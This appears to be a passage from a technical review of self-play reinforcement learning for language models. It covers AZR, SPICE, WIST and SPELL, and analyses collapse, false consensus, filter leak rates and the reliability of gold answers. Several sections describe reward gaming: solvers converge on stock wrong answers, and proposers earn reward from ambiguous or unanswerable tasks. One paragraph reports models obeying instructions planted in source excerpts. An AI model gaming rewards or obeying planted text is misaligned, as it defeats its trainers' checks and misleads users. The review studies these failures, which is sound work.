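When the solver is rewarded for agreement among its attempts, the unfiltered runs collapse because the attempts come to agree on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues measure this as the gap between the average agreement reward and the true accuracy. In both unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning nearly all the attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. At that point the advantages are all zero, so training cannot correct the solver.

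Pu and colleagues found that broken tasks earned higher rewards than sound ones once the solver had settled on a false consensus, so low rewards can't be relied on to limit the harm from bad tasks. The likely reason is that when a program has a definite output, careful tracing leads different attempts to the same answer, so rewarding agreement favors the correct one. If the program crashes, no answer has that advantage, and the easiest way for the attempts to agree is to fall back on a stock answer. The same weights handle the sound tasks, so this habit can spread to them.

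Scoring against the interpreter's output rules out this kind of false consensus, but the unfiltered Python runs still collapsed because the proposer began to write programs with ambiguous outputs. The printed results depended on the order in which Python stores a set, on how it displays decimal fractions, or on side effects. For example, a program that prints a set of three words might print them in any of six orders. The interpreter records one order as the gold answer, so even a solver that reasons about the program correctly will usually be marked wrong.

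Pu and colleagues say that the reward becomes uninformative as such programs fill the pool. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its score fell from 0.14 to almost zero. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a maths model on a fixed set of problems with random gold answers, and it ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, depending on the benchmark. An arbitrary recorded output is much like a random gold answer, so it is at least plausible that training on such outputs actively damaged the solver.

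Ambiguous programs cannot exist in the small language, so this route to collapse disappears. The two unfiltered runs that scored the solver against the truth ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting level of 0.53. The two that rewarded agreement still fell well below that level. Pu and colleagues infer that false consensus comes from the training process, while the other kind of collapse comes from Python. In their view, the small language's design excludes the programs that the filter would otherwise remove.

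### A proposer that knows the true outputs

Giving the proposer better information made one of the failures happen sooner. With no filter and a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run whose proposer reward used true outputs reached false consensus in fewer steps than the run that used the proposer's own outputs, and both ended near zero. With the filter on, the same combination of rewards was stable at 0.67.

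Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer's programs, which are cleaner and better structured when the proposer has access to the truth, so the solver's attempts agree sooner. This explanation is in tension with their other observation, that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The explanation also makes it harder to understand why the filter prevents the collapse, since the filter admits only clean programs.

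Another possible explanation is the reward formula. A proposer scored against the truth gets the most reward when the solver is wrong, so it has a direct incentive to find tasks on which the solver's consensus is false. The agreement reward then trains the solver towards that consensus. A proposer scored against its own stated outputs has a weaker incentive to do this, since its own mistakes also raise its reward. This explanation also needs a reason why the filter blocks the effect, perhaps that wrong answers to sound programs tend to differ from one another. The published runs do not distinguish between the two explanations.

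The only evidence for the effect is one pair of Python runs. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. This neither supports nor contradicts the effect, because final accuracy doesn't measure how fast a run collapses.

### Letting some invalid tasks through

Real filters are rarely perfect, so it matters how many invalid tasks a filter can admit before training fails. Pu and colleagues tested this on Python with a filter that admitted every valid task and admitted each invalid one with a fixed probability, from 0 to 100%. Neither the proposer's nor the solver's reward used true outputs in these runs.

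At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out output prediction barely changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. The model therefore collapsed somewhere between 20% and 40%, although the problem was already visible in the training data at 5%.

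Pu and colleagues report a further threshold at a leak rate of 70%, where the average over a broader mix of tests first fell below its level before training, though only from 0.316 to 0.305. The more important loss came earlier, when the average fell from 0.619 with a strict filter to 0.329 at a leak rate of 40%. Anyone who only compared that average with the untrained model's would have missed the collapse.

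These percentages are shares of the invalid proposals, not of the training pool. If half of all proposals are valid, a 40% leak makes about 29% of the newly admitted tasks invalid. If 90% are valid, the figure is about 4%. A leak rate that is safe in one system may therefore be unsafe in another. The share of valid proposals can also change a lot during training. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about video, the share of proposals that passed an execution check rose from 80.7% to 94.9% as a 4-billion-parameter model trained.

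In a separate run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps before allowing a 5% leak, to test whether the harm came from bad tasks early in training. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686. Surprisingly, the run with a 5% leak from the start did better, with a late average of 0.668. Perhaps a leak does more damage to a model that has trained on clean tasks, but it is at least as likely that runs with a small leak fail only some of the time. With only one run of each, there is little reason to trust the apparently safe range below 20%.

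### Why training on fixed tasks tolerates more

Collapse at 40% looks surprising beside research on noisy scoring. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 fixed programming problems and randomly reversed the scores of whole groups of attempts. Performance stayed within about 1 point of clean training up to a 20% reversal rate, and within about 2 points at 30%. It dropped clearly at 40%. (The uncertainty is larger than these gaps: at 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.)

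The algebra of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every score in a group turns each reward $r_i$ into $1-r_i$, which flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i.$$

At 30% the average signal is 40% of its normal size, but it still points the right way.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition. Let TPR be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer, and FPR the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The average reward is TPR for a correct answer and FPR for a wrong one, so learning depends on the difference, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. The paper's model predicts that if $J$ is positive, noise slows learning without changing the final result, and that if $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

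The test used a 3-billion-parameter model and about 10,000 fixed Python problems, with five runs per setting. Accuracy started at 12.8% and reached 20.8% with perfect scoring, 18.6% with $J = 0.7$, and 13.4% with $J = 0$. At $J = -0.1$, it fell to 0.16%. With $J = 0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when the only scoring errors were rejecting correct answers, and 14.6% when the only errors were accepting wrong ones. The runs ended after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether those with noisy scoring would eventually have caught up.

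Pu and colleagues apply the same index to their leaky filter. The filter accepts all valid tasks and accepts invalid ones at the leak rate $\varepsilon$, so $J = 1 - \varepsilon$, which is 0.6 at the point of collapse. They infer that self-play amplifies noise because bad tasks in the pool lead the proposer to write more bad tasks. This may well happen, but the comparison does not establish it. Rad and colleagues' $J$ measures errors in scoring answers, whereas $\varepsilon$ measures errors in admitting tasks, and a broken program has no correct answer for a checker to accept or reject. The solver in the leak experiment also had an agreement reward, which can fail even without a proposer. Training the same solver on a fixed pool with the same share of broken tasks would show how much the feedback through the proposer adds.

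The kind of error explains part of the difference. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up in training, so the errors tended to cancel over many visits, whereas a wrong gold answer is wrong on every visit. When Zhu and Kang used a maths model's own wrong answers as the gold ones, performance fell steadily further below that of clean training, from 1.5 points lower with 10% of answers wrong to 9.8 points lower with all of them wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reconciles most of the conflicting results by distinguishing random errors, which mostly slow training down, from errors that the model can learn to trigger, which may cause collapse even when they start out rare.

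Self-play gives a model another way to trigger grading errors, because the model also chooses the tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied fixed programming problems whose tests were too weak to catch every mistake. Wrong programs did not become more common during training, although nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated on particular problems. The fixed set limits how often a solver sees such problems, but a proposer that gets more reward from them can write more of them.

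### How far the filter is enough

According to the abstract of Pu and colleagues' paper, a strict filter is sufficient for stability even when the reward has "no access to ground truth". The reward does lack that access, but the system as a whole still depends on the interpreter, which runs every program before the solver sees it. The filter withholds the program's output and passes on only the fact that it has one.

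The solver improved from 0.14 to 0.67 without being told a correct output, nearly as much as it did with full scoring. For this task, knowing that a question had a definite answer helped almost as much as knowing the answer. This is presumably because a model tracing a short program several times reaches the right output more often than any one wrong output. When the most common answer is wrong, as with the 70 in the earlier counting problem, the filter would not help.

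The filter may also prove insufficient in longer training, since agreement rewards can fail even on sound problems, as they did for Shafayat and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which every reward based on the model's own outputs eventually failed on large training sets, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Pu and colleagues' filtered runs did not collapse, but they stopped at 700 steps, which is too early to show that the filter prevents collapse.

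The converse claim, that no reward is enough without the filter, holds only for the Python runs. In the small language, scoring against the truth avoided collapse even without the filter. All of the runs used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and several findings about faulty rewards in Qwen models have failed to carry over to other models. Qwen models were also used in 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed.

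Strict filtering probably also helps only when the check is reliable. The two-run test makes few mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite work on maths problems where only 25 to 39% of the answers approved by a much weaker check were correct. Using that check to weight votes improved on plain majority voting in every comparison, but using it to discard answers made results worse.

### A shortage of new tasks

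The strict filter gave the best accuracy, but the solver in those runs still ran out of things to learn. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool, or roughly one new task from the 128 proposals produced at each step (16 for each of eight prompts). In the run that used true outputs for both rewards, accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while new tasks were arriving. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on stored tasks, and then stalled.

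When the filter was loosened to leak rates of up to 20%, the share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat. It rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of accepted proposals to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems and to a separate requirement that tasks be suitably difficult for the solver.

They do not define that requirement, but *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a common version, which discards problems that the current solver always or never gets right. This rule discards most problems once the solver is good at them. If the solver has a 99% chance of success on each attempt, it will get all eight attempts right on 92% of tasks, leaving 8% usable. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% are left. If the proposer's programs have become too easy or too similar, a solver can reach that level on them while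 still failing a third of the held-out test.

Tasks can also drop out because they are too hard. AZR gives its proposer no reward for a task that the solver never gets right, but the reward as Pu and colleagues write it has no such exception, so it is highest for those tasks. Some of the shortage may therefore come from their choice of reward rather than a lack of invention. To relieve it, they suggest a better-designed curriculum and a periodic supply of tasks from outside the loop.

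## SPICE: questions and answers taken from documents

AZR's Python interpreter can check only tasks written as programs. SPICE, by Liu and colleagues, takes its questions and gold answers from documents, so it can ask about almost any subject that people have written about. Its gold answers are less certain to be correct than AZR's, however, because they come from the model being trained, which can misread a passage, rather than from an interpreter that computes them.

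### From a passage to a question

The corpus contains 20,000 documents. Half come from Nemotron-CC-Math, a collection of mathematical web pages, and half from NaturalReasoning, which covers a wider range of subjects. For each task, the system picks a random passage of up to about 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The proposer reads the passage and writes a question with a gold answer. The solver, which has the same weights as the proposer, sees only the question and answers it eight times. A rule-based checker compares each attempt with the gold answer.

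The proposer chooses between a multiple-choice question with four options and a free-form question whose answer is a whole number, a mathematical expression or a phrase of at most three words.

Withholding the passage from the solver gives the proposer information the solver lacks, an asymmetry that is absent in R-Zero. If the solver could read the passage too, it could answer many questions just by finding the right sentence.

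Liu and colleagues give an example of how the questions change during training, using a passage about the scale of the solar system. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Moon must look as large as the Sun in a solar eclipse. At step 50, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states.

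At step 480, it used the same passage to ask about an alien planet. The planet's moon is 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km and produces perfect eclipses of a star the size of the Sun. The solver has to work out how far away the star is. Because the moon and the star look equally large, their ratios of diameter to distance must match:

$$\frac{3{,}475}{374{,}000} = \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{d}$$

This gives about 149.7 million km, and the nearest option is 149,600,000 km.

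The later question is much better, but its answer also depends less on the document. The gold answer is a number from the passage, yet the passage has nothing to say about alien planets. The proposer seems to have chosen 374,000 km so that the calculation would end at the known distance to the Sun. Its reasoning was correct here, but the passage would have contained the same number if it had been wrong. (A solver might also recognise 149,600,000 km as the Sun's distance and choose it without calculating anything.)

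### The reward for middling difficulty

SPICE bases the proposer's reward on the variance of the solver's scores, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.01}\right).$$

The reward peaks at a pass rate of one half. With eight attempts, it works out as follows:

| Correct answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1 |

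The rewards for five to eight correct answers are the same as those for three down to zero. An invalid question gets −0.1. A question that the solver gets right once in eight attempts gets the highest reward under AZR's formula, but only 0.37 under SPICE's.

The update subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the solver nearly always or nearly never gets right. If one answer in eight is correct, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. Without the division, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5.

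### How much of the gain comes from documents

Liu and colleagues trained four small open models and averaged each model's scores over seven maths benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks. The OctoThinker models among them are based on Llama. In the version with a stronger proposer, a fixed 32-billion-parameter model writes questions from the same documents.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | AZR | Stronger fixed proposer | SPICE |
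|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE has the highest score in every row. But all the methods improve on the starting model, including R-Zero, which is ungrounded, so the 9.1 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained don't measure the effect of the documents. Documents are also not enough by themselves, since the two 8-billion-parameter models ended up below R-Zero when the proposer was fixed, even with a much stronger proposer.

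The closest thing to a direct test of the documents' effect is an ablation (a run with one part of the system removed) on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Training without documents gained 4.9 points over the base model, and documents added another 3.2. Liu and colleagues explain that the full system's score of 44.9 also benefits from mixing question formats and from the variance reward. The score without documents, 40.7, is also AZR's overall score. If both figures come from the same run, the two systems being compared differ in much more than their use of documents.

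On OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's eleven published benchmark scores also match the best score of any other method to the decimal place. Separate measurements are unlikely to match this often, so reruns by other groups are especially useful here.

Two groups have rebuilt SPICE. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) used its own documents and took the R-Zero scores from another paper. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which extends SPICE to the open web, trained SPICE on mathematical documents for only 50 steps and ran R-Zero's released code. Each cell below gives SPICE's gain over the starting model, then its lead over R-Zero.

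| Starting model | Original paper | DARC rerun | WIST rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.1 / 5.4 | 8.3 / 2.0 | 8.5 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5.7 / 2.4 | 4.0 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 10.5 / 4.9 | – | 12.0 / 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 11.9 / 2.5 | 13.8 / 3.2 | 8.5 / 0.8 |

SPICE is ahead every time, so documents probably help. But its lead shrinks in all but one of the reruns and nearly disappears on Qwen3-8B-Base.

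Much simpler training can also produce large gains. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the next word of the documents, with no questions or rewards. Its maths average rose from 53.1 to 62.9, close to the 63.6 that SPICE reached when they reran it. SPICE had a clearer advantage in general reasoning (33.5 against 31.3) and in maths on the 8-billion-parameter model (67.9 against 65.5).

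Wingard cautioned that a gain over the starting model is weak evidence that AZR's tasks are sound, and the same applies to SPICE. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that some models get much better at maths even when the reward has no correlation, or a negative one, with the correct answer.

### Which documents, formats and rewards work best

Liu and colleagues also varied the corpus and the question format on Qwen3-4B-Base. They concluded that mixing both kinds of documents and both question formats gave the best overall result, but their individual benchmark scores do not support this. The averages below are recalculated from those scores. The overall averages for maths documents, free-form questions and multiple choice are 1 to 2 points higher than in the paper's summary tables.

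| Training material | Maths | General reasoning | All eleven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths documents only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Free-form questions only | 52.7 | 31.8 | 45.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 46.9 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Both kinds of each | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Mixing balances maths and general reasoning more evenly but does not raise the average. What the model gets better at depends largely on the choice of documents. Multiple-choice questions help on the general reasoning benchmarks, perhaps partly because those benchmarks use the same format.

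In the comparison of proposer rewards, the variance reward scored 44.9 and R-Zero's reward 43.6. A simple threshold, which gives a reward of 1 for any question the solver gets right sometimes but not always, scored 41.4. AZR's reward came last with 40.7, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that harder questions are not always better to learn from. But all eleven benchmark scores behind that 40.7 match those reported in the main comparison for the AZR system, which used no documents. The row is probably a copy of that result, and if so, the lower score could be due to the reward, the lack of documents, or both. The variance reward's lead over R-Zero's is only 1.3 points, and both rewards peak at a pass rate of one half.

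### Whether documents prevent false answers

SPICE accepts a question as valid if its format is right and the software can parse it. No step checks that the gold answer follows from the passage, although Liu and colleagues say that taking answers from real text removes the problem of fabricated gold answers. The prompt instructs the proposer to quote supporting sentences, solve its own question and return nothing if the passage is unsuitable. These instructions probably help, but the proposer's reward doesn't depend on whether the quotes support the answer.

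The proposer can misread the passage or make a mistake in a calculation based on it. Because only the proposer sees the passage, it can also write questions that can't be answered without it. The solar system passage describes a model in which a circle 2 cm wide represents the Earth. Suppose the proposer asks, "How wide is the circle that represents the Earth in a scale model?" and offers 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm. The gold answer, 2 cm, matches the passage, but nobody can work it out from the question. The prompt requires self-contained questions, but again no separate check enforces this.

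The reward would not reliably discourage such a question. A solver that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, and two correct answers out of eight earn the proposer 0.82. The same is true if the gold answer is arbitrary. Because the number of lucky guesses varies, the expected reward is about 0.68. A sound question that the solver gets right half the time has an expected reward of 0.91, but one that it gets right nine times in ten has only 0.32. A proposer whose questions have become too easy can therefore earn more by making them unanswerable.

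This calculation assumes that the solver spreads its guesses across the options. If all eight attempts pick the same wrong option, the reward drops to 0.04. An arbitrary free-form answer also earns about 0.04, because a guess will almost never match it. The free-form format therefore gives some protection that multiple choice doesn't. Judging by the recalculated averages, using it alone would not have lowered the overall score.

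A stricter difficulty band wouldn't solve the problem, because a good question about a fact the solver has yet to learn can have the same 25% pass rate as a question whose answer the proposer made up. Documents are supposed to make questions about unfamiliar facts possible.

How often this happens in SPICE is unknown. The paper's appendices give no measured error rate for the gold answers, such as the one Huang and colleagues published for R-Zero. An experiment on 128 documents, which paired the solver and proposer from different points in training, provides some indirect evidence. With the solver from step 200, the pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer advanced to step 640. Liu and colleagues conclude that the questions got harder, but a growing share of wrong gold answers would also lower the pass rate.

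The reverse pairing is more reassuring, because with the proposer from step 200, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85% as the solver advanced. If 20% of the gold answers had been arbitrary, a solver that guessed those at random and answered everything else correctly would have had a pass rate of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%. So no more than about a fifth of the answers can have been arbitrary. But the solver shares weights with the proposer, so it may make the same mistakes and match the proposer's wrong answers. The later proposer, which writes more elaborate questions, could also have a higher error rate.

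Fan and colleagues tested more directly how much a passage helps a small model answer correctly. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base's answers with and without the source document, counting only the questions where the results differed. The answers given with the document were better on only 50.9% of these questions. For documents of more than 5,000 tokens the figure was 39.2%, so long documents hurt more often than they helped. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, did a little better, with 53.9% overall. These results don't carry over directly to SPICE, because its proposer can choose a question whose answer it has already found. But they do show that a small model given the right text won't necessarily use it well.

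In DARC, several copies of the solver read the document and vote on the gold answer. When Fan and colleagues withheld the document from the voters but still used questions written from documents, the maths average fell from 66.7 to 65.0 and the general average from 34.1 to 33.6. Showing the voters the document therefore raised both averages, but by much less than the total gain from training. DARC also has a second model check that each question is based on its document, a kind of filter that SPICE lacks.

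### Good difficulty, poor questions

A question with a correct gold answer isn't necessarily worth training on. *CasePlay* (2026) tested this by running SPICE on 4,281 medical case reports and having a larger model grade questions with a pass rate of exactly 50%, which earn the full reward. The grading rubric covered whether a question required several clues from the case and more than one step of reasoning, and whether its wrong options were plausible. On a scale from 0 to 1, 31.3% of the graded questions scored 0.6 or lower.

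Training on a random selection of these questions raised the average on seven medical and science benchmarks from 63.1 to 63.5, while training on those that scored above 0.6 raised it to 64.3. The difference is small, but it suggests that rewarding difficulty alone doesn't get all the training value out of a document. The rubric didn't test whether the gold answers were correct, so the 31.3% is not an error rate.

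SPICE's questions also kept drawing on the same parts of each report. *CasePlay* divided each report into about 48 facts and tracked what share of them the questions had used. For SPICE, the share levelled off at 33%. In a related version that also wrote questions from the whole report without being told what to focus on, 64.5% of the questions asked for a diagnosis. CasePlay's own proposer is given a topic for each question, in rotation from a list of up to four made before training. The questions became more varied, but the share of facts used rose only to 42%.

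Liu and colleagues write that they saw no saturation with 20,000 documents and that the corpus limits the method. The medical results suggest that the proposer can also stop producing new questions long before it has used all the text. A larger corpus would help, as would a better way of reading the existing documents.

### What document-based questions leave out

SPICE covers more subjects than AZR, but it still needs answers that a simple program can check, so it can't use questions that call for an explanation. Even with short answers, exact matching can reject a correct response. If the gold answer is "Newton's third law", it rejects "action and reaction", although both refer to the same principle.

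The system also cannot detect an error in the source. Suppose a web page swaps two digits and gives the Moon's diameter as 3,745 km. A solver that knows the real figure will keep disagreeing with the gold answer, so the question will earn little reward and the solver will learn almost nothing from it. But if the fact is less familiar, training can teach the solver the mistake, and this risk is greatest on the subjects where the model most needs the documents.

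The corpus also limits what the proposer can ask about, and people have to choose it. Liu and colleagues call SPICE's interaction with the world "admittedly thin", since it consists of sampling a document and showing it to the proposer. They also acknowledge that the resulting tasks still come from human experience. One extension is to use each passage as the starting point for an entire programmed environment, rather than just a question, as in *SPADE* (2026). Another is to let the system search for its own documents.

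### WIST: collecting documents during training

WIST starts from the name of a subject, such as "mathematics", and gathers web pages about it during training. The model divides the subject into a tree of topics up to four levels deep. One published branch runs from mathematics to calculus, differential equations, and the method of undetermined coefficients. The last topic in a branch becomes a web search query. The proposer then writes questions from the pages found, as in SPICE, and its reward uses the same formula.

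The tree grows through an extra "unknown" branch under each topic. When the system selects that branch, the model proposes a new subtopic. At the upper levels, the subtopic's name must closely match the title of a Wikipedia article, which stops the model from inventing fields of study. Topics at the lowest level don't have to match a title.

The system chooses where to search next by recording whether recent questions on each subtopic were at a useful difficulty, which means three to five correct answers in eight attempts. It uses only the last five results for each subtopic, because one that was useful earlier may have become too easy. If $s$ of those results were useful and $f$ were not, the system draws a random number for that subtopic from the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+s, 1+f)$, which has a mean of $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. It then follows the subtopic with the highest number.

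For example, a topic with four useful results out of five has an average draw of 0.71, and a topic with one out of five has 0.29. If these are the only two topics, the system still picks the weaker one about 4% of the time, which lets it check whether that topic has become useful. This method, called Thompson sampling, also favours exploring topics with few results, because their draws vary more.

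Web pages need more cleaning than a prepared corpus. WIST blocks some sites, partly to avoid pages containing benchmark questions, and rejects pages whose titles are too far in meaning from the topic. It then removes menus, advertisements and near-duplicates. With only basic removal of page code, Qwen3-4B-Base's overall score fell from 43.1 to 42.0.

The full WIST system scored slightly higher than SPICE on four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in maths and general reasoning. On Qwen3-4B-Base, WIST scored 43.1, SPICE 41.8 and R-Zero 40.6. When WIST chose its topics at random, it scored 41.9, about the same as SPICE. So open web pages were roughly as useful as a prepared corpus, and choosing topics by difficulty added about a point. The exception was OctoThinker-3B, where SPICE scored 25.2 and WIST 24.5. Li and colleagues suspect that noisy pages harm small models more, and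 that small models are worse at dividing up a subject.

Qwen3-4B-Base did no better with a tree built by the larger Qwen3-14B, scoring 42.5, compared with 43.1 with the tree it built itself. Li and colleagues think this is because the larger model chose narrower and harder topics, which led to fewer questions that the smaller one could learn from.

WIST's main attraction is that it can move to a new subject without anyone preparing a new corpus. Li and colleagues tested this in medicine, where SPICE used a collection of papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. The table gives each method's average score on three medical benchmarks at its best point in training.

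| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.9 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 40.2 | 45.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 49.1 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 59.1 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, at least, documents made far more difference here than in maths, and SPICE beat R-Zero by 8 points. Outside text should help most with specialist facts, which are hard to reach by reasoning alone. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. *CasePlay* first trained the same model briefly on worked examples, which raised its average on a different set of benchmarks from 41.0 to 63.1. SPICE then added only 0.6 points, while R-Zero lowered the score by 0.7. Some of the large gain in the table may therefore come from learning how to answer exam questions, which a few thousand examples can also teach.

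In physics, WIST raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 4.7 to 10.0 out of 100 on PhyBench, a benchmark that gives partial credit for formulas. Li and colleagues had no comparable physics corpus for SPICE, so the result doesn't show whether searching the web works better than using well-chosen physics documents.

WIST's gold answers have the same weakness as SPICE's, because its rules check the form of a question and not whether the page supports the answer. Its topic selection does tend to favor topics full of good questions over topics full of unanswerable ones, because a four-option question with an arbitrary answer gets three to five correct guesses out of eight only about 32% of the time, compared with 71% for a sound question that the solver has an even chance of getting right. But the proposer still receives a reward of 0.82 when two of the eight guesses are correct by luck, and the pages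 now come from sites that nobody has checked for accuracy.

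## SPELL, POP and SCOPE: checking document-based questions and grading open-ended answers

SPICE and WIST check the form of a question but not whether the source text supports it. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write questions that the source text does not support. It used prompted models with no self-play training, so its figures describe a proposer before any reward has changed its behavior.

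### How often questions lose touch with the text

Each model received a random excerpt and one of five prompts, which asked for a factual question, a summary request, a request to restructure the information, a practical use or a creative discussion. The excerpts came from a machine-learning paper, the records of ten patients and a set of 16 research papers. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then judged whether each question was based on its excerpt and copied up to three short passages as evidence. Only passages that appeared word for word in the text counted towards coverage.

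| Source | Size of generator | Supported (%) | Unsupported (%) | Unfilled template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning paper | 4B | 70.9 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Machine-learning paper | 32B | 86.8 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Patient records | 4B | 74.7 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| Patient records | 32B | 88.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Research papers | 4B | 94.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Research papers | 32B | 95.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

(An unfilled template still has a placeholder where the name of a section or document should be. The rows leave between 1 and 9% of questions unclassified.)

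The larger generator eliminated unfilled templates but reduced unsupported questions much less, except on the patient records. The true share of bad tasks is probably higher than the table shows, because the judge accepted a creative question if it drew on any concept in the excerpt. The judge also checked only the questions, so a question in the "supported" column can still have a wrong answer.

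The share of unsupported questions depends heavily on the type of prompt. In a separate test on a table with 600 cells, 0.5% of the 32B model's factual questions were unsupported, compared with 47.8% of its summary requests and 90.4% of its creative questions. SPICE's short-answer questions are most like the factual ones, so its error rate may well be at the low end. The risk is greater for systems that ask for open-ended work.

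Alimaskina and colleagues also tracked how much of each text served as evidence for the questions. This coverage rose quickly and then levelled off. The models wrote about 65,000 questions on the research papers, which contain about 98,000 tokens, yet around a fifth of the text supported no question, while other passages supported five or more.

This is partly because models pick passages by their appearance. Adding a banner that called a dull paragraph the most important in the excerpt raised the share of questions about that paragraph from 25.2% to 36.3%. When the researchers scattered a fake fragment of web-page code through the documents, 53–85% of questions were about the fragment, depending on the source. That may be why WIST, which takes its pages from the open web, did better when the pages were thoroughly cleaned. Assigning each question to a particular sentence in advance reduced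 the share of questions about the fragment to 17–53%, though such questions can miss connections between parts of a text.

Source text can also corrupt the answers. When an excerpt had an instruction planted in the middle, such as an order to reply with a fixed phrase, models followed it 88% of the time on average. A keyword filter reduced this to 13%. In a system like SPICE, a reply that follows a planted instruction could become a gold answer.

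### SPELL: a test without the documents

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to answer questions about long collections of text. The proposer (called the questioner) reads five documents from a group of related ones and writes a question with a gold answer. The solver (called the responder) then gets the whole group and has to find the relevant documents in it. In SPICE, by contrast, the solver gets no text.

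SPELL's grounding filter tests whether a question needs the documents. The solver first attempts the question once without them. If the gold answer appears in that attempt, the system discards the question and gives the proposer a reward of −0.5. "In which year did the First World War end?" would fail, even if one of the documents gives the date. A question about a small company's operating margin in 2019 would almost certainly pass.

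Yang and colleagues write that the filter prevents hallucinated questions, but it isn't well suited to that. A made-up gold answer passes more easily than a true one, because an attempt from memory is less likely to match it. A single attempt is also a noisy test. If a four-option question needs the documents, a random guess will still be right a quarter of the time, and the filter will then reject the question. A question that the solver can answer from memory half the time has an even chance of passing.

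The better protection against false answers is that the solver reads the documents before its eight scored attempts. If the text doesn't support a free-form gold answer, the attempts will usually all miss it, and the proposer gets nothing. (The exception is a misreading that both roles share, which is possible because they have the same weights.) For a pass rate $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the proposer's reward is

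$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2}{2\,(1/6)^2}\right).$$

This reward drops much faster than SPICE's as the solver's success rate moves away from one half. Two correct answers out of eight give a reward of 0.32, compared with 0.82 in SPICE. If the solver guesses at random on a four-option question with an arbitrary gold answer, the proposer's expected reward is about 0.38 instead of 0.68. But a sound question that the solver gets right nine times in ten has an expected reward of only 0.11, so an unanswerable question can still receive a higher reward than an easy one.

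### SPELL's verifier

The same model also acts as a verifier, which judges whether a response means the same as the gold answer. It judges each response eight times and takes the majority. The response scores 1 if the verifier accepts it or if it contains the gold answer word for word. The verifier can accept a correct paraphrase, such as "action and reaction" for "Newton's third law". It can't detect a wrong gold answer, because it compares the two answers without the documents.

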